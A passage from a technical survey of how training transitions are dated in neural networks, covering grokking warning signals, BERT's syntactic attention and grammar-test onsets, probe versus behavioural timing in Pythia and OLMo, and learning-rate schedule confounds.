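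Measured against that date, the weight path starts to spread out before grokking in Dyck and modular arithmetic, but on SCAN its concentration keeps increasing through grokking and afterwards. Xu concludes that the defect is a general precursor and concentration is not. The Dyck result again depends on the threshold. In seed 42, the share peaks at step 600, 2,300 steps before the 98% date but exactly at the 95% date. The modular arithmetic result is also unclear, because the first paper describes concentration in that task as increasing as grokking progresses.

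Two other signals come from the matrices W_Q and W_K, which determine which tokens an attention head attends to. One is the size of W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q, which is zero when the two matrices give the same product in either order. The other is the gap between the two largest singular values of W_Q, which shows whether one direction dominates that matrix. In a typical modular addition run, the two largest singular values of W_Q become almost equal at step 1,700, the defect rises at 2,000, the size of W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q peaks at 2,700, one direction comes to dominate W_Q at 2,800, and accuracy passes 90% at 3,100.

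On Dyck and SCAN, one direction becomes dominant only after grokking. The matrix signal's bump comes at step 600 in all three Dyck runs, and in seed 42 accuracy also reaches 95% at that step. In SCAN seed 137, the bump comes at step 1,500, before the defect's onset at 1,700, which reverses the order Xu gives for all six runs. Only the defect comes before grokking on all three tasks, and its dating rule is also the most lenient.

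### What the power law measures

The SCAN fit is

lead ≈ 0.149 · t^1.18

where t is the grokking step. A lead can't be longer than t, because the onset would then fall before the start of training. The formula passes that limit at about step 39,000. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps. The actual lead was 112,000. The Dyck formula has the same problem beyond about step 51,000, and gives roughly 70,600 steps for a run that grokked at 68,000. The law can't be extrapolated to slower training, although slow training is where Xu expects it to be most useful.

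An exponent above 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a fixed onset would produce one too. If the onset always came at step c, whatever the network was doing, its lead over a jump in accuracy at step t would be t − c. On logarithmic axes, the slope of that lead would be t/(t − c), which is always greater than 1. Replacing every SCAN onset with step 1,000 and refitting the same 11 runs gives nearly the same law, with an exponent of 1.21 and 98.5% of the variance explained, compared with 1.18 and 99.0% for the real onsets.

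The real onsets move a little with the learning rate. On SCAN they range from step 700 to step 3,000, while the grokking step varies by a factor of 68. Comparing runs with the same settings is a better test of whether an earlier onset means earlier grokking. In the 22 pairs of runs in Xu's tables that share a task and a learning rate, the run with the earlier onset grokked first in 9 pairs and second in 8, and the onsets tied in the other 5. In the Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the order is fully reversed, with onsets at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500 followed by grokking at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, respectively.

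The three tied Dyck runs in the table above all have their onset at step 200. Xu measured the defect every 100 steps in these runs, so step 200 is the third measurement at the latest, and the baseline comes from the first three. The onset is therefore about as early as the rule allows. It is also the same for a run that settled at 98% by step 2,900 and one that took until step 7,500.

### Runs that never grok

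A warning signal should also be absent when grokking doesn't follow. In the two modular operations that never grok, the defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold condition. It grew by a factor of at least 513 in the operations that do grok, so the two groups eventually separate cleanly. But Xu points out that the curves overlap early on, when a warning would be useful. The operations that normally grok also show a comparable rise when trained without weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, but then fail to generalise. Xu concludes that the defect shows that the loss landscape is reorganising, but not whether the network will grok.

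The follow-up reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but it counts controls that grokked as false positives. A false positive for a warning signal would be a control in which the defect crossed its threshold.

A run can also grok without a detectable onset. One SCAN run did so at step 2,500, so the defect came first in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The modular arithmetic exponent comes from the 43 grokking runs with a detectable onset, out of 72 runs of the four operations. Xu describes these operations as grokking at every learning rate, so up to 29 runs grokked without a detectable onset. The fixed floor of 20 may explain many of them, because at the highest learning rate the defect never rises above about 20 to 60. These runs are evidence that the onset, at least as the rule defines it, is not necessary for grokking.

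### An alarm with its errors counted

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) built a warning signal for grokking and reported its errors as well as its lead times. They trained transformers on modular addition and recorded, every two steps, the log-probability the network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarised these values by 19 quantiles. Within each window of 500 steps, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change from one record to the next. The residual is the share of the movement that the rule does not reproduce, so it is high when the outputs change irregularly.

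The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. The grokking date is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%. The main test used 17 runs with new seeds, 5 of which grokked.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 100% | 92% | 1,774 steps |
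| 10 times baseline, two windows | 80% | 50% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 40% | 25% | Not given |

A looser threshold gives a longer lead but more false alarms, because the curve crosses a lower threshold earlier and more often. A lead therefore means little without the false-alarm rate of the rule that produced it, and Xu does not report that rate.

Under the middle rule, ten runs had an alarm before any grokking, and four of them (40%) went on to grok, compared with 29% of all runs. The AUROC looks much better at about 0.93, but it measures how well the scores rank finished runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen run that did not grok. An alarm during training needs a fixed threshold, and the threshold used here set off the alarm in half of the runs that did not grok.

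The sample is also very small. The 95% interval for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps, counting only alarms that came before grokking. When Wang and colleagues include the grokking run whose alarm came late, the median falls to 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426. The same rule gave no alarms on a second set of seeds, which had 5 runs that grokked and 11 that did not. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the choice of seeds and don't claim to have calibrated the threshold.

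The residual can also lag behind accuracy. In runs with the standard weight decay, it peaks at step 4,374 on average, about 1,000 steps after accuracy reaches 99%. Dating the residual by its peak, a method often used for LLC and Hessian curves, would therefore place it after grokking. The highest peaks occur in runs without weight decay, which don't grok within the 6,000 training steps.

The total size of the weights, a much simpler quantity, is better than the residual at telling the runs apart. On another pool of 22 runs, it has an AUROC of 0.98, while the highest value of the residual has one of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. The residual does seem to mark a period when the network is easily disturbed, whether or not grokking follows. When Wang and colleagues added the same random disturbance to the weights at different times, the effect on accuracy over the next 1,000 steps was about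 three times larger in windows with a high residual.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use the activations just before the output layer. They compute how these activations vary across 512 inputs and find the share p_k of the variance along each of d principal directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

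H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

H is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary along only one. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, H falls from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time test accuracy reaches 99%, at step 14,360 on average.

The paper's main finding is that H drops below a critical value of 0.609 in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps before grokking. This combines results from two different rules. The 1,020-step lead comes from a rule that detects a drop in H of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. The value 0.609 is the average of H at the moment of grokking, so on average a run reaches it when it groks rather than before. The individual values at grokking range from 0.584 to 0.654, and since H falls steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609. In a replication with five seeds, three grokked while H was still above 0.609.

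The rule based on a sudden drop fires before grokking on modular addition. It did less well on a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, where it fired before grokking in 5 of 10 runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the short time before grokking, since these runs grokked after about 4,400 steps and the rule needs a 1,000-step window. H also gave a clear false alarm in a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, where it fell from 0.76 to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

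They also use H to forecast grokking. The time left is roughly proportional to (H − 0.609)^1.65, a formula that explains about 54% of the variation. They report an average error of 4.1% and an average warning of 12,370 steps, but the two figures describe different moments. The error is measured just before grokking, as a percentage of the time since training began. At step 14,360, one step before grokking, a 4.1% error is about 590 steps. The warning is counted from the first forecast that comes within 20% of the right answer, but someone watching the run could not tell when that had happened. The 95% interval for a single forecast, about 6,000 steps either way, is more useful.

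H does still track a real change in the network's representation. In the replication, H fell as the activations aligned with sine and cosine waves of the correct answer, which such networks are known to use to build modular addition. The correlation between H and this alignment averaged −0.82. The alignment grows throughout the plateau in test accuracy, which supports the view that the geometric change starts long before the jump. But the change is gradual, so it has no obvious onset to use as a boundary.

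### Signals that change along with accuracy

Other geometric measures give no advance sign of the jump in accuracy. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of directions the matrix uses in practice. In the run the paper describes in detail, the rank grows during memorisation and throughout the rise in test accuracy, and begins to fall only when accuracy reaches 95%. By that stage of a run, the spectral entropy of the activations has been falling for thousands of steps. Both quantities measure compression, so whether a network compresses before it groks depends on whether you measure its weights or its activations.

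*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses local intrinsic dimension as its signal, an estimate of how many directions a cloud of points fills around each point. It rises to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and drops sharply to about 5 at the grokking step. The drop also comes earlier when the network has more training data and groks earlier, so this signal matches grokking more closely than any of the onset dates above.

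A measure based on the Hessian behaves similarly. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) defines a "sharpness dimension" that uses all of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of only the largest. It rises while test accuracy is improving slowly, falls sharply during the jump, and rises again once accuracy reaches 100%. Its turning points would therefore mark the start and end of the jump, but they wouldn't give a warning during the flat part of the curve.

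*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a question of which low-loss region the network ends up in, and uses singular learning theory to compare the regions. If that is right, the LLC should change when the network moves between regions, as it did in the small autoencoder, and there is no reason to expect a change thousands of steps earlier. Checking this requires closely spaced LLC estimates from several runs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the LLC at 100 checkpoints, 250 steps apart, but from only one grokking run.

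### Changing the geometry on purpose

If a geometric change helps to cause grokking, blocking it should delay the jump in accuracy, and encouraging it should make the jump happen earlier. Such experiments could show that a signal measures something that contributes to grokking, even when its timing is uncertain.

In modular arithmetic, Xu shrank the part of each gradient that lay outside a 16-dimensional space, built from the main directions in which the weights moved during an earlier run. Shrinking that part by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Removing it entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs, but so did confining the network to 16 random directions, and few networks could learn much with 16 directions out of 290,000. The 75% reduction is more informative because the same reduction with random directions delayed grokking by less than 50 steps. However, that control may be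 weaker than it looks, because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so shrinking nearly the whole gradient evenly would change little.

Xu then did the opposite, repeatedly pushing the weights along the commutator direction. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, so in modular arithmetic a higher defect does not make grokking happen earlier. The blocking experiments show that the network needs to move in many directions, not that it needs a high defect.

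The follow-up reports faster grokking on the other two tasks, but the effects are hard to separate from differences between seeds. On SCAN, a mild disturbance led to grokking at about step 8,500. Xu calls this 32% faster than the fastest undisturbed run, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the gain is 11%. Ordinary runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment grokked even sooner, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. A stronger disturbance stopped SCAN runs from grokking at all. On Dyck, a single strong disturbance brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500, earlier than any of the three ordinary runs at that learning rate. Blocking delayed it to 4,500, which is within the ordinary runs' range of 2,900 to 7,500. The earlier grokking on Dyck is the best evidence that the defect, or something that rises with it, can speed up grokking.

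To test the role of spectral entropy, Truong and colleagues kept activations from concentrating during training by blending 10% of another example's activations into each example's. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average, and 8,304 steps later when they also matched the size of the weights to its course in normal training. They acknowledge that the blending also makes the task harder in other ways. All ten runs in the first experiment still grokked, although they describe the blending as keeping spectral entropy from falling below the critical value. If it did, grokking does not require spectral entropy to cross that value.

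Wang and colleagues tested whether their alarm was useful for controlling training. They halved the learning rate when the alarm went off and compared this with halving it at a fixed or random step. Halving it at the alarm gave no reliable speed-up, and one run in ten failed to grok, whereas every run grokked under the other two schedules.

The clearest intervention concerns the size of the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, either froze the total size of the weights or switched off weight decay as soon as the network had memorised its training data. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. They also derive a forecast of the delay between memorisation and grokking:

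delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_mem is the sum of the squared weights at memorisation, V* is the value at which accuracy jumps, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. The constant κ corrects for the optimiser and is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. With κ and V* set from one group of runs, the formula predicted the delay in 26 others with an average error of 17.7%, although the delays varied by a factor of 41. Delays differ by about 20% even between runs with identical settings, which leaves little room for a more accurate prediction.

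Much of that success comes from η and λ, which the researcher sets and doesn't have to measure during training. Doubling either one halves the predicted delay. But the formula does predict the length of the delay, which the defect's onset does not do among runs with the same settings. It also needs no boundary in the signal, because the forecast comes from the rate at which the size of the weights declines. That decline is smooth from memorisation to grokking, so a changepoint rule would find no boundary partway through the delay.

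## BERT learning syntax: attention structure, loss and grammar tests

In grokking, many of the leads between signals come from comparing the start of one change with the end of another. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), who are not the group behind the autoencoder study, use the same rule to date both signals in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They follow the language model BERT as it learns English grammar, and compare a change in its attention with a later change in its test results. They also interfere with the first change to see how that affects the second.

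BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Chen and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer version on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. They analysed only the first 300,000 steps because later training was numerically unstable in some runs.

### Two scores and one dating rule

In a dependency parse, each word attaches to a parent word. In "ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests". Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in one type of dependency relation, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure.

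To measure attention structure, researchers take each attention head and guess that a word's parent is the word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. For each type of grammatical relation, they keep the head that gives the most accurate guesses. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of parents guessed correctly using these heads in 1,000 newspaper documents with known parses.

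The second score comes from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other contains an error, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden tokens. BERT gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

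Both dates come from the rule

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

A curve's break is the step where it speeds up most, measured over Δ steps on either side. The break in UAS is the structure onset, and the break in BLiMP accuracy is the capabilities onset. For a falling loss curve, the sign must be reversed, as with the dating rule used for POLCA, because otherwise the date marks the end of a drop.

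The date the rule gives depends on Δ. For the S-curve from the first section, centred on step 10,000, it is about step 8,600 with Δ = 1,000 and about step 7,100 with Δ = 5,000, the value Chen and colleagues use as an example. If a score jumps all at once, the Δ steps before the jump all tie for first under the rule, so a Δ of 5,000 can date the jump up to 5,000 steps too early.

### The dates and the gap between them

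Chen and colleagues mark the two onsets on their graphs but do not give their step numbers. They say that the steep drop in loss consistently spans 20,000–30,000 steps across seeds. The structure onset comes at the start of this drop and the capabilities onset during its second part. If the drop runs from step 20,000 to step 30,000, the structure onset is near step 20,000 and the capabilities onset comes less than 10,000 steps later, so their step numbers differ by less than a factor of 1.5. This reading fits their remark that the change comes well after the learning rate stops rising at step 10,000. If 20,000–30,000 steps is instead the length of the drop, the gap between the onsets could be longer.

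Either way, a Δ of 5,000 leaves the size of the gap very uncertain. The order of the onsets is more reliable, because UAS has already levelled off by the time the second part of the loss drop begins. The loss curve has only one steep drop, so you could not tell from it alone that two changes happened.

UAS jumps at about the same point in training for all three seeds, although it is less stable afterward in some than in others. Chen and colleagues also checked five runs from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models trained from different seeds. In these runs, UAS levels off early, within 20,000 steps, and BLiMP accuracy also appears to rise by then. The saved checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

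Two further checks make it less likely that the measurement method created the jumps. The jumps remain when the researchers replace right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, such as the attention weight on the correct word, and when they plot the results against how far the weights have moved instead of the number of steps.

### When complexity turns

Chen and colleagues also tracked the complexity of the network, mainly with two measures. The first is intrinsic dimension, a signal familiar from grokking. They estimate it by applying a method called TwoNN to the vectors that BERT computes for whole texts, treated as points in space. For each point, it compares the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions,

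probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x = x^(−d)

In one dimension, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest neighbour about half of the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in a thousand cases. The observed ratios of these two distances therefore give an estimate of the dimension d.

The second measure is Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. The researchers approximate it with the squared length of the loss gradient.

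| Signal | At the structure onset | At the capabilities onset |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Steep fall begins | Still falling |
| UAS | Jumps | Already level |
| BLiMP accuracy | Dips on some tests | Rises on most tests |
| Intrinsic dimension | Turns from falling to rising | Turns from rising to falling |
| Fisher information | Sharp rise begins | Rise ends and a slow fall begins |
| Size of the weights | No turn reported | Starts to rise faster |

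Both complexity measures therefore turn at both onsets, as far as the graphs show. Chen and colleagues don't report how far each turn is from its onset, or how close the two must be to count as a match. The intrinsic dimension curve is also an average over three seeds, which would blur a short lead or lag.

The match with Fisher information is weaker evidence than it looks. In plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, one step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. The Fisher approximation is therefore close to a measure of how fast the loss is falling, and should rise during a steep drop whatever the network is learning. BERT's optimiser rescales the gradients, which weakens this relationship but doesn't remove it.

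Intrinsic dimension is not directly tied to the loss in this way, and calculating it requires no information about grammar. Its two turning points are therefore better evidence that something in the network changes at both times.

### Suppressing and promoting the attention structure

The attention structure could help cause the later improvement in grammar, or it could be a side effect that comes first. Comparing finished models doesn't support a causal link. Across all 25 MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy. They report an R² of −317, which is impossible for an ordinary fitted line evaluated on the data it was fitted to, so their scatter plot is better evidence than the number. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise found that syntax probes don't explain how well models do on grammar tests.

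Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of attention between syntactically linked words)

For each linked pair, the term uses the strongest attention from any head. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps.

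| Attention structure | Loss, 100,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

With suppression throughout training, neither onset is clearly visible, BLiMP accuracy ends up lower, and the loss is higher. The higher loss alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because promotion raises the loss even more but leaves BLiMP accuracy at its normal level or slightly above. The drop therefore also depends on what the penalty removes.

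Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" is too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because the suppressed model still scores well above the 50% expected from guessing. It has about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing at 100,000 steps, and about half at 300,000. More structure doesn't clearly improve grammatical ability. In the promoted model, the capabilities onset comes before UAS levels off, which suggests the structure only has to reach some threshold.

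The timing experiments are stronger evidence of a causal link. Suppressing the structure for the first 3,000 steps makes the structure onset come earlier once the penalty is removed. Longer suppression delays and weakens the jump in UAS until no clear jump remains. When these interventions move the structure onset, the capabilities onset still comes after it. If the structure onset came first but was unrelated to the capabilities onset, moving one should not move the other.

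However, the penalty also reduces the model's attention to nearby words in general, because syntactically linked words are often close together. The second onset could therefore depend on attention to nearby words, of which specialised syntactic heads are only one form. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause may be something closely associated with the structure they measured. The experiments make it likely that the first onset marks part of the cause of the second, but they don't isolate that part.

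Suppression also produces a new boundary at about step 6,000, when the suppressed model's loss starts to fall faster without the usual jump in UAS. Chen and colleagues link this break to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words, so a break in the loss is not enough to show that BERT is learning syntax. As training continues, the model gets better at predicting words from shorter and shorter contexts in a series of separate jumps, while its overall loss falls smoothly. Ending the suppression during the transition around step 6,000 gave worse models on every measure than ending it earlier or later.

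### Datasets of different sizes

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, asked whether the amount of data or the length of training makes syntactic heads appear. To separate the two, which grow together in ordinary training, they trained a smaller BERT, with 4 layers of 8 heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each main run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so the model saw the smallest set 2,560 times and the largest about 43 times. For most comparisons, they used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text (early stopping).

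The syntax score rises sharply over a range of dataset sizes, and the loss curves change abruptly in the same range. Within a single run, the score and the loss move together if the dataset is large enough. On small datasets, the model overfits early and syntactic structure doesn't form. The training loss can therefore fall a long way without any change in the syntax score, and only the held-out loss distinguishes these runs from those where the structure forms.

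These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because Catteau and colleagues use the single best head for all relations together, while the earlier study picks a head for each relation. When Catteau and colleagues scored the four most common relations separately, all four emerged at about the same dataset size. They did not run BLiMP, so their study tests the link between the loss and the onset of structure, but not whether structure emerges before performance on grammar tests improves.

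They also trained at learning rates from half to four times the usual 0.0001, with two seeds. The syntax score jumped and then levelled off at every rate. They do not list when these jumps happened, but report that the dataset size needed for the jump depends on the learning rate, because early stopping selects a different checkpoint at each rate.

A simplified attention model that they solve mathematically suggests how the date itself should shift. In this model, a head's alignment m with a hidden feature starts close to zero and grows exponentially:

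m(τ) = m(0) · e^(Cτ)

τ is training time, and C measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around the starting point. The alignment reaches a visible size ε at time (1/C) · log(ε/m(0)). In plain gradient descent with small steps, each step advances τ by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps needed to reach ε.

If every boundary in a run moved in this way, the number of steps between them would also halve, but the ratios between their dates would stay the same. This is a reason to compare dates as ratios when learning rates differ, but it is only a rough guide for BERT, whose optimiser and changing learning rate make training more complicated.

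The same C determines how much data the simplified model needs. With α training sequences per dimension and a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the training objective near m = 0 is approximately

constant + ½(λ − αC) · m²

Zero alignment is best until α exceeds λ/C, after which the head can lower the objective by aligning with the feature. Catteau and colleagues prove the correspondence only for the first feature a head learns, assuming a strong penalty in the fixed-data case and tiny starting weights in the training case. The correspondence suggests that some training boundaries mark when the network has seen enough data, but it doesn't suggest that BERT's boundary is one of them.

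The model also suggests that signals comparing attention heads can report a boundary too early. When the penalty is weak, there is a range of dataset sizes in which two heads differ only because they have fitted different noise. A detector based on head separation would report a boundary in that range, before either head had learned the feature that requires them to specialise.

### Probe dates and behavioural dates in other models

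The internal signal doesn't always come first, and in several newer studies the size of its lead depends heavily on the probe.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a probe could locate a change in a model's activations very early in training, long before the model could report it. They disturbed the activations of OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints, at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was correct 99.1% of the time and the model's answers 89.6%.

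The probe already scored 37.2% before any training, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A rule that dates the probe signal by its first score above chance would therefore give step 0, when the network has learned nothing. The behavioural date also depends on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a later layer, the finished model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time, so a 50% threshold would give no date.

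The step at which a probe first succeeds also depends on the examples used. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained the same kind of probe on four sets of sentence pairs at early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps. The probe began to detect morally loaded words at step 1,000, sentiment at 2,000, moral meaning that depends on several words at 5,000, and grammatical errors at 6,000. Across four seeds, the step for moral meaning that depends on several words ranged from 4,000 to 7,000, so its order relative to grammar is uncertain. The probe could succeed at step 1,000 by recognising individual words, so that result does not establish the onset of moral understanding.

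A gap between a probe's results and a model's answers can also come from how the answers are evaluated. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which a model must choose between answers 0 and 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. It therefore always chooses 0, even though the score for answer 1 shows which answer is correct. Someone who looked only at the model's choices would conclude that this information had not reached the output.

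They tested for this on a task in which Pythia-1.4B must remember which item belongs to which name. On the finished model's errors, a decoder that read its internal state found the correct item 14.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for one that read its output scores. The comparison is imprecise because there were so few examples, but it gives no sign that the internal state held more information than the output. Chen and colleagues' continuous version of BLiMP partly guards against this problem, because it can detect an improvement before the model's preference changes.

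In other models, attention patterns and the abilities related to them appear too close together to tell which came first. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at steps that varied widely between seeds. The relevant attention patterns appeared between the same two checkpoints as the abilities, and those checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart.

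The researchers then copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the new ability. They chose those heads by their effect on the same example, which favours a large result, but the experiment still shows that changing attention alone can produce most of the jump. It complements the BERT experiments, which test what happens when the attention pattern is missing during training.

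The order can also reverse. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models match verbs to their subjects, as in "the key to the cabinet is". At step 512, no model had reached 2% accuracy on a test that required both the singular and plural versions to be right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy across ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model was 96.9%.

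The mechanism kept changing after that. In the larger Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the information about number at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

| Study | Internal change | Behavioural change | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | UAS jumps | BLiMP accuracy rises | Internal first |
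| Rubin and colleagues | Probe at 98.3% by 8.4 billion tokens | Answers still at chance then | Internal first, partly before training |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Attention patterns form | Correct answer appears | Same checkpoint interval |
| Yao and colleagues | Main head changes by step 18,000 | High accuracy by step 2,000 | Behaviour first |

A grammar test would miss the later change in Pythia-1B, because the model already did well on the test. A score like UAS could miss it too, because it uses whichever head is best for each relation and could stay level while one head replaces another.

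## Pythia and GPT-2: schedules, data changes and loss spikes as shared causes

Several of the Pythia dates so far are close together. For example, the 410-million-weight models learned subject-verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000, and Pythia's learning rate stops rising within that interval, at step 1,430. A change in the training set-up like this one affects the whole network at once, so it can shift every signal at the same step. Detectors could then agree closely on a date even if the network learned no specific skill at that step.

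### Speed along the same path

Most large runs follow a schedule that raises the learning rate to a peak during warm-up and lowers it during decay. The rate scales each update, so the schedule controls how fast the weights change, even if it doesn't affect the path they take.

To see what this does to the signals, let τ(t) be the sum of the learning rates up to step t, a rough measure of how far the network has moved. If a signal depends only on that distance, S = s(τ), its slope per step is

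dS/dt = η(t) · s′(τ)

where η(t) is the learning rate. Halving the rate at some step halves the slope of every such signal at that step. A rule that looks for changes of slope would find the same date in the loss, the size of the weights and the probe scores.

Turning points are safer because, in this simple case, the schedule only stretches or compresses the time axis. It can change the step at which a peak, trough or form occurs, but it can't create one. The LLC rule is only partly protected from schedule effects, because a low learning rate flattens every slope and can produce near-plateaus.

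### The edge of stability

The learning rate η can also change the path itself, because it limits how sharply the loss can curve. For a loss of ½hw², with one weight w and curvature h, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so the weight approaches the minimum only if h is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last.

*Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) summarises a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues. When they trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the largest Hessian eigenvalue first rose to 2/η and then oscillated around it. Researchers call this second phase the edge of stability.

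The limit, 2/η, ties Hessian statistics to the learning-rate schedule. For a network at the edge, doubling the learning rate halves the largest eigenvalue, and cutting the rate to a tenth lets it rise tenfold. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* gives peak rates of 0.001 for that model and 0.0003 for the 410-million-weight one, so under plain gradient descent the limits would be 2,000 and about 6,700. Pythia uses Adam, which rescales each weight's update, so the limit applies to a rescaled Hessian instead.

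Warm-up lowers curvature. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes this as warm-up's main effect, with the network moving gradually into regions where it can train at a high learning rate. In that study's runs, warm-ups of 1–5% of training gave noisy loss curves, and a 10% warm-up gave noticeably smoother ones. A Hessian curve could therefore reach its low point at the end of warm-up, whatever the network is then learning.

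### What to expect from each signal

The table lists the effects predicted from how the signals work. A real run may show only some of them.

| Event | Loss | Curvature | Size of the weights | LLC estimate | Path of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up ends | Slope changes | Stops falling | Slope changes | Slope changes | Speed stops rising |
| Learning rate decays | Extra drop, then levels off | Can rise | Changes more slowly | Can rise | Slows down |
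| Training data change | Bends, or jumps if the test text changes too | Jumps if measured on the new data | Slope changes | Jumps if measured on the new data | Can turn |
| Loss spikes | Rises, then usually recovers | Rises, then falls | Can jump | Unreliable, possibly negative | Leaves its course and may return |

The LLC estimate is nβ times the gap between the average loss nearby and the checkpoint's own loss. When the learning rate falls, the updates become less noisy and the checkpoint settles lower in its loss valley. If its loss drops by 0.07 while the nearby average stays the same, the estimate rises by about 1.6 at nβ = 23, a setting used for the small language model. That rise is as large as the dip between that model's second and third boundaries. The real effect should be smaller, because the sampler starts from the checkpoint and the nearby average would fall too. During a loss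 spike, the checkpoint's own loss is unusually high, so the estimate falls and can turn negative.

### Pythia's schedule

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained each of its models for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, saving checkpoints at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. After warm-up, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models in the style of Pythia, gives the standard warm-up as 1,430 steps, or 1% of Pythia's training.

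In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with nine new seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that many measurements start to change around step 1,000. The table combines their dates for these changes with others from the Pythia family.

| Change | Reported steps | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn gender agreement | 100–1,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
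| Output layer reorganises | 512–1,600 | He and colleagues |
| Models learn subject-verb agreement | 512–2,000 | Yao and colleagues |
| Benchmark accuracy and linguistic probes start to improve | About 1,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |
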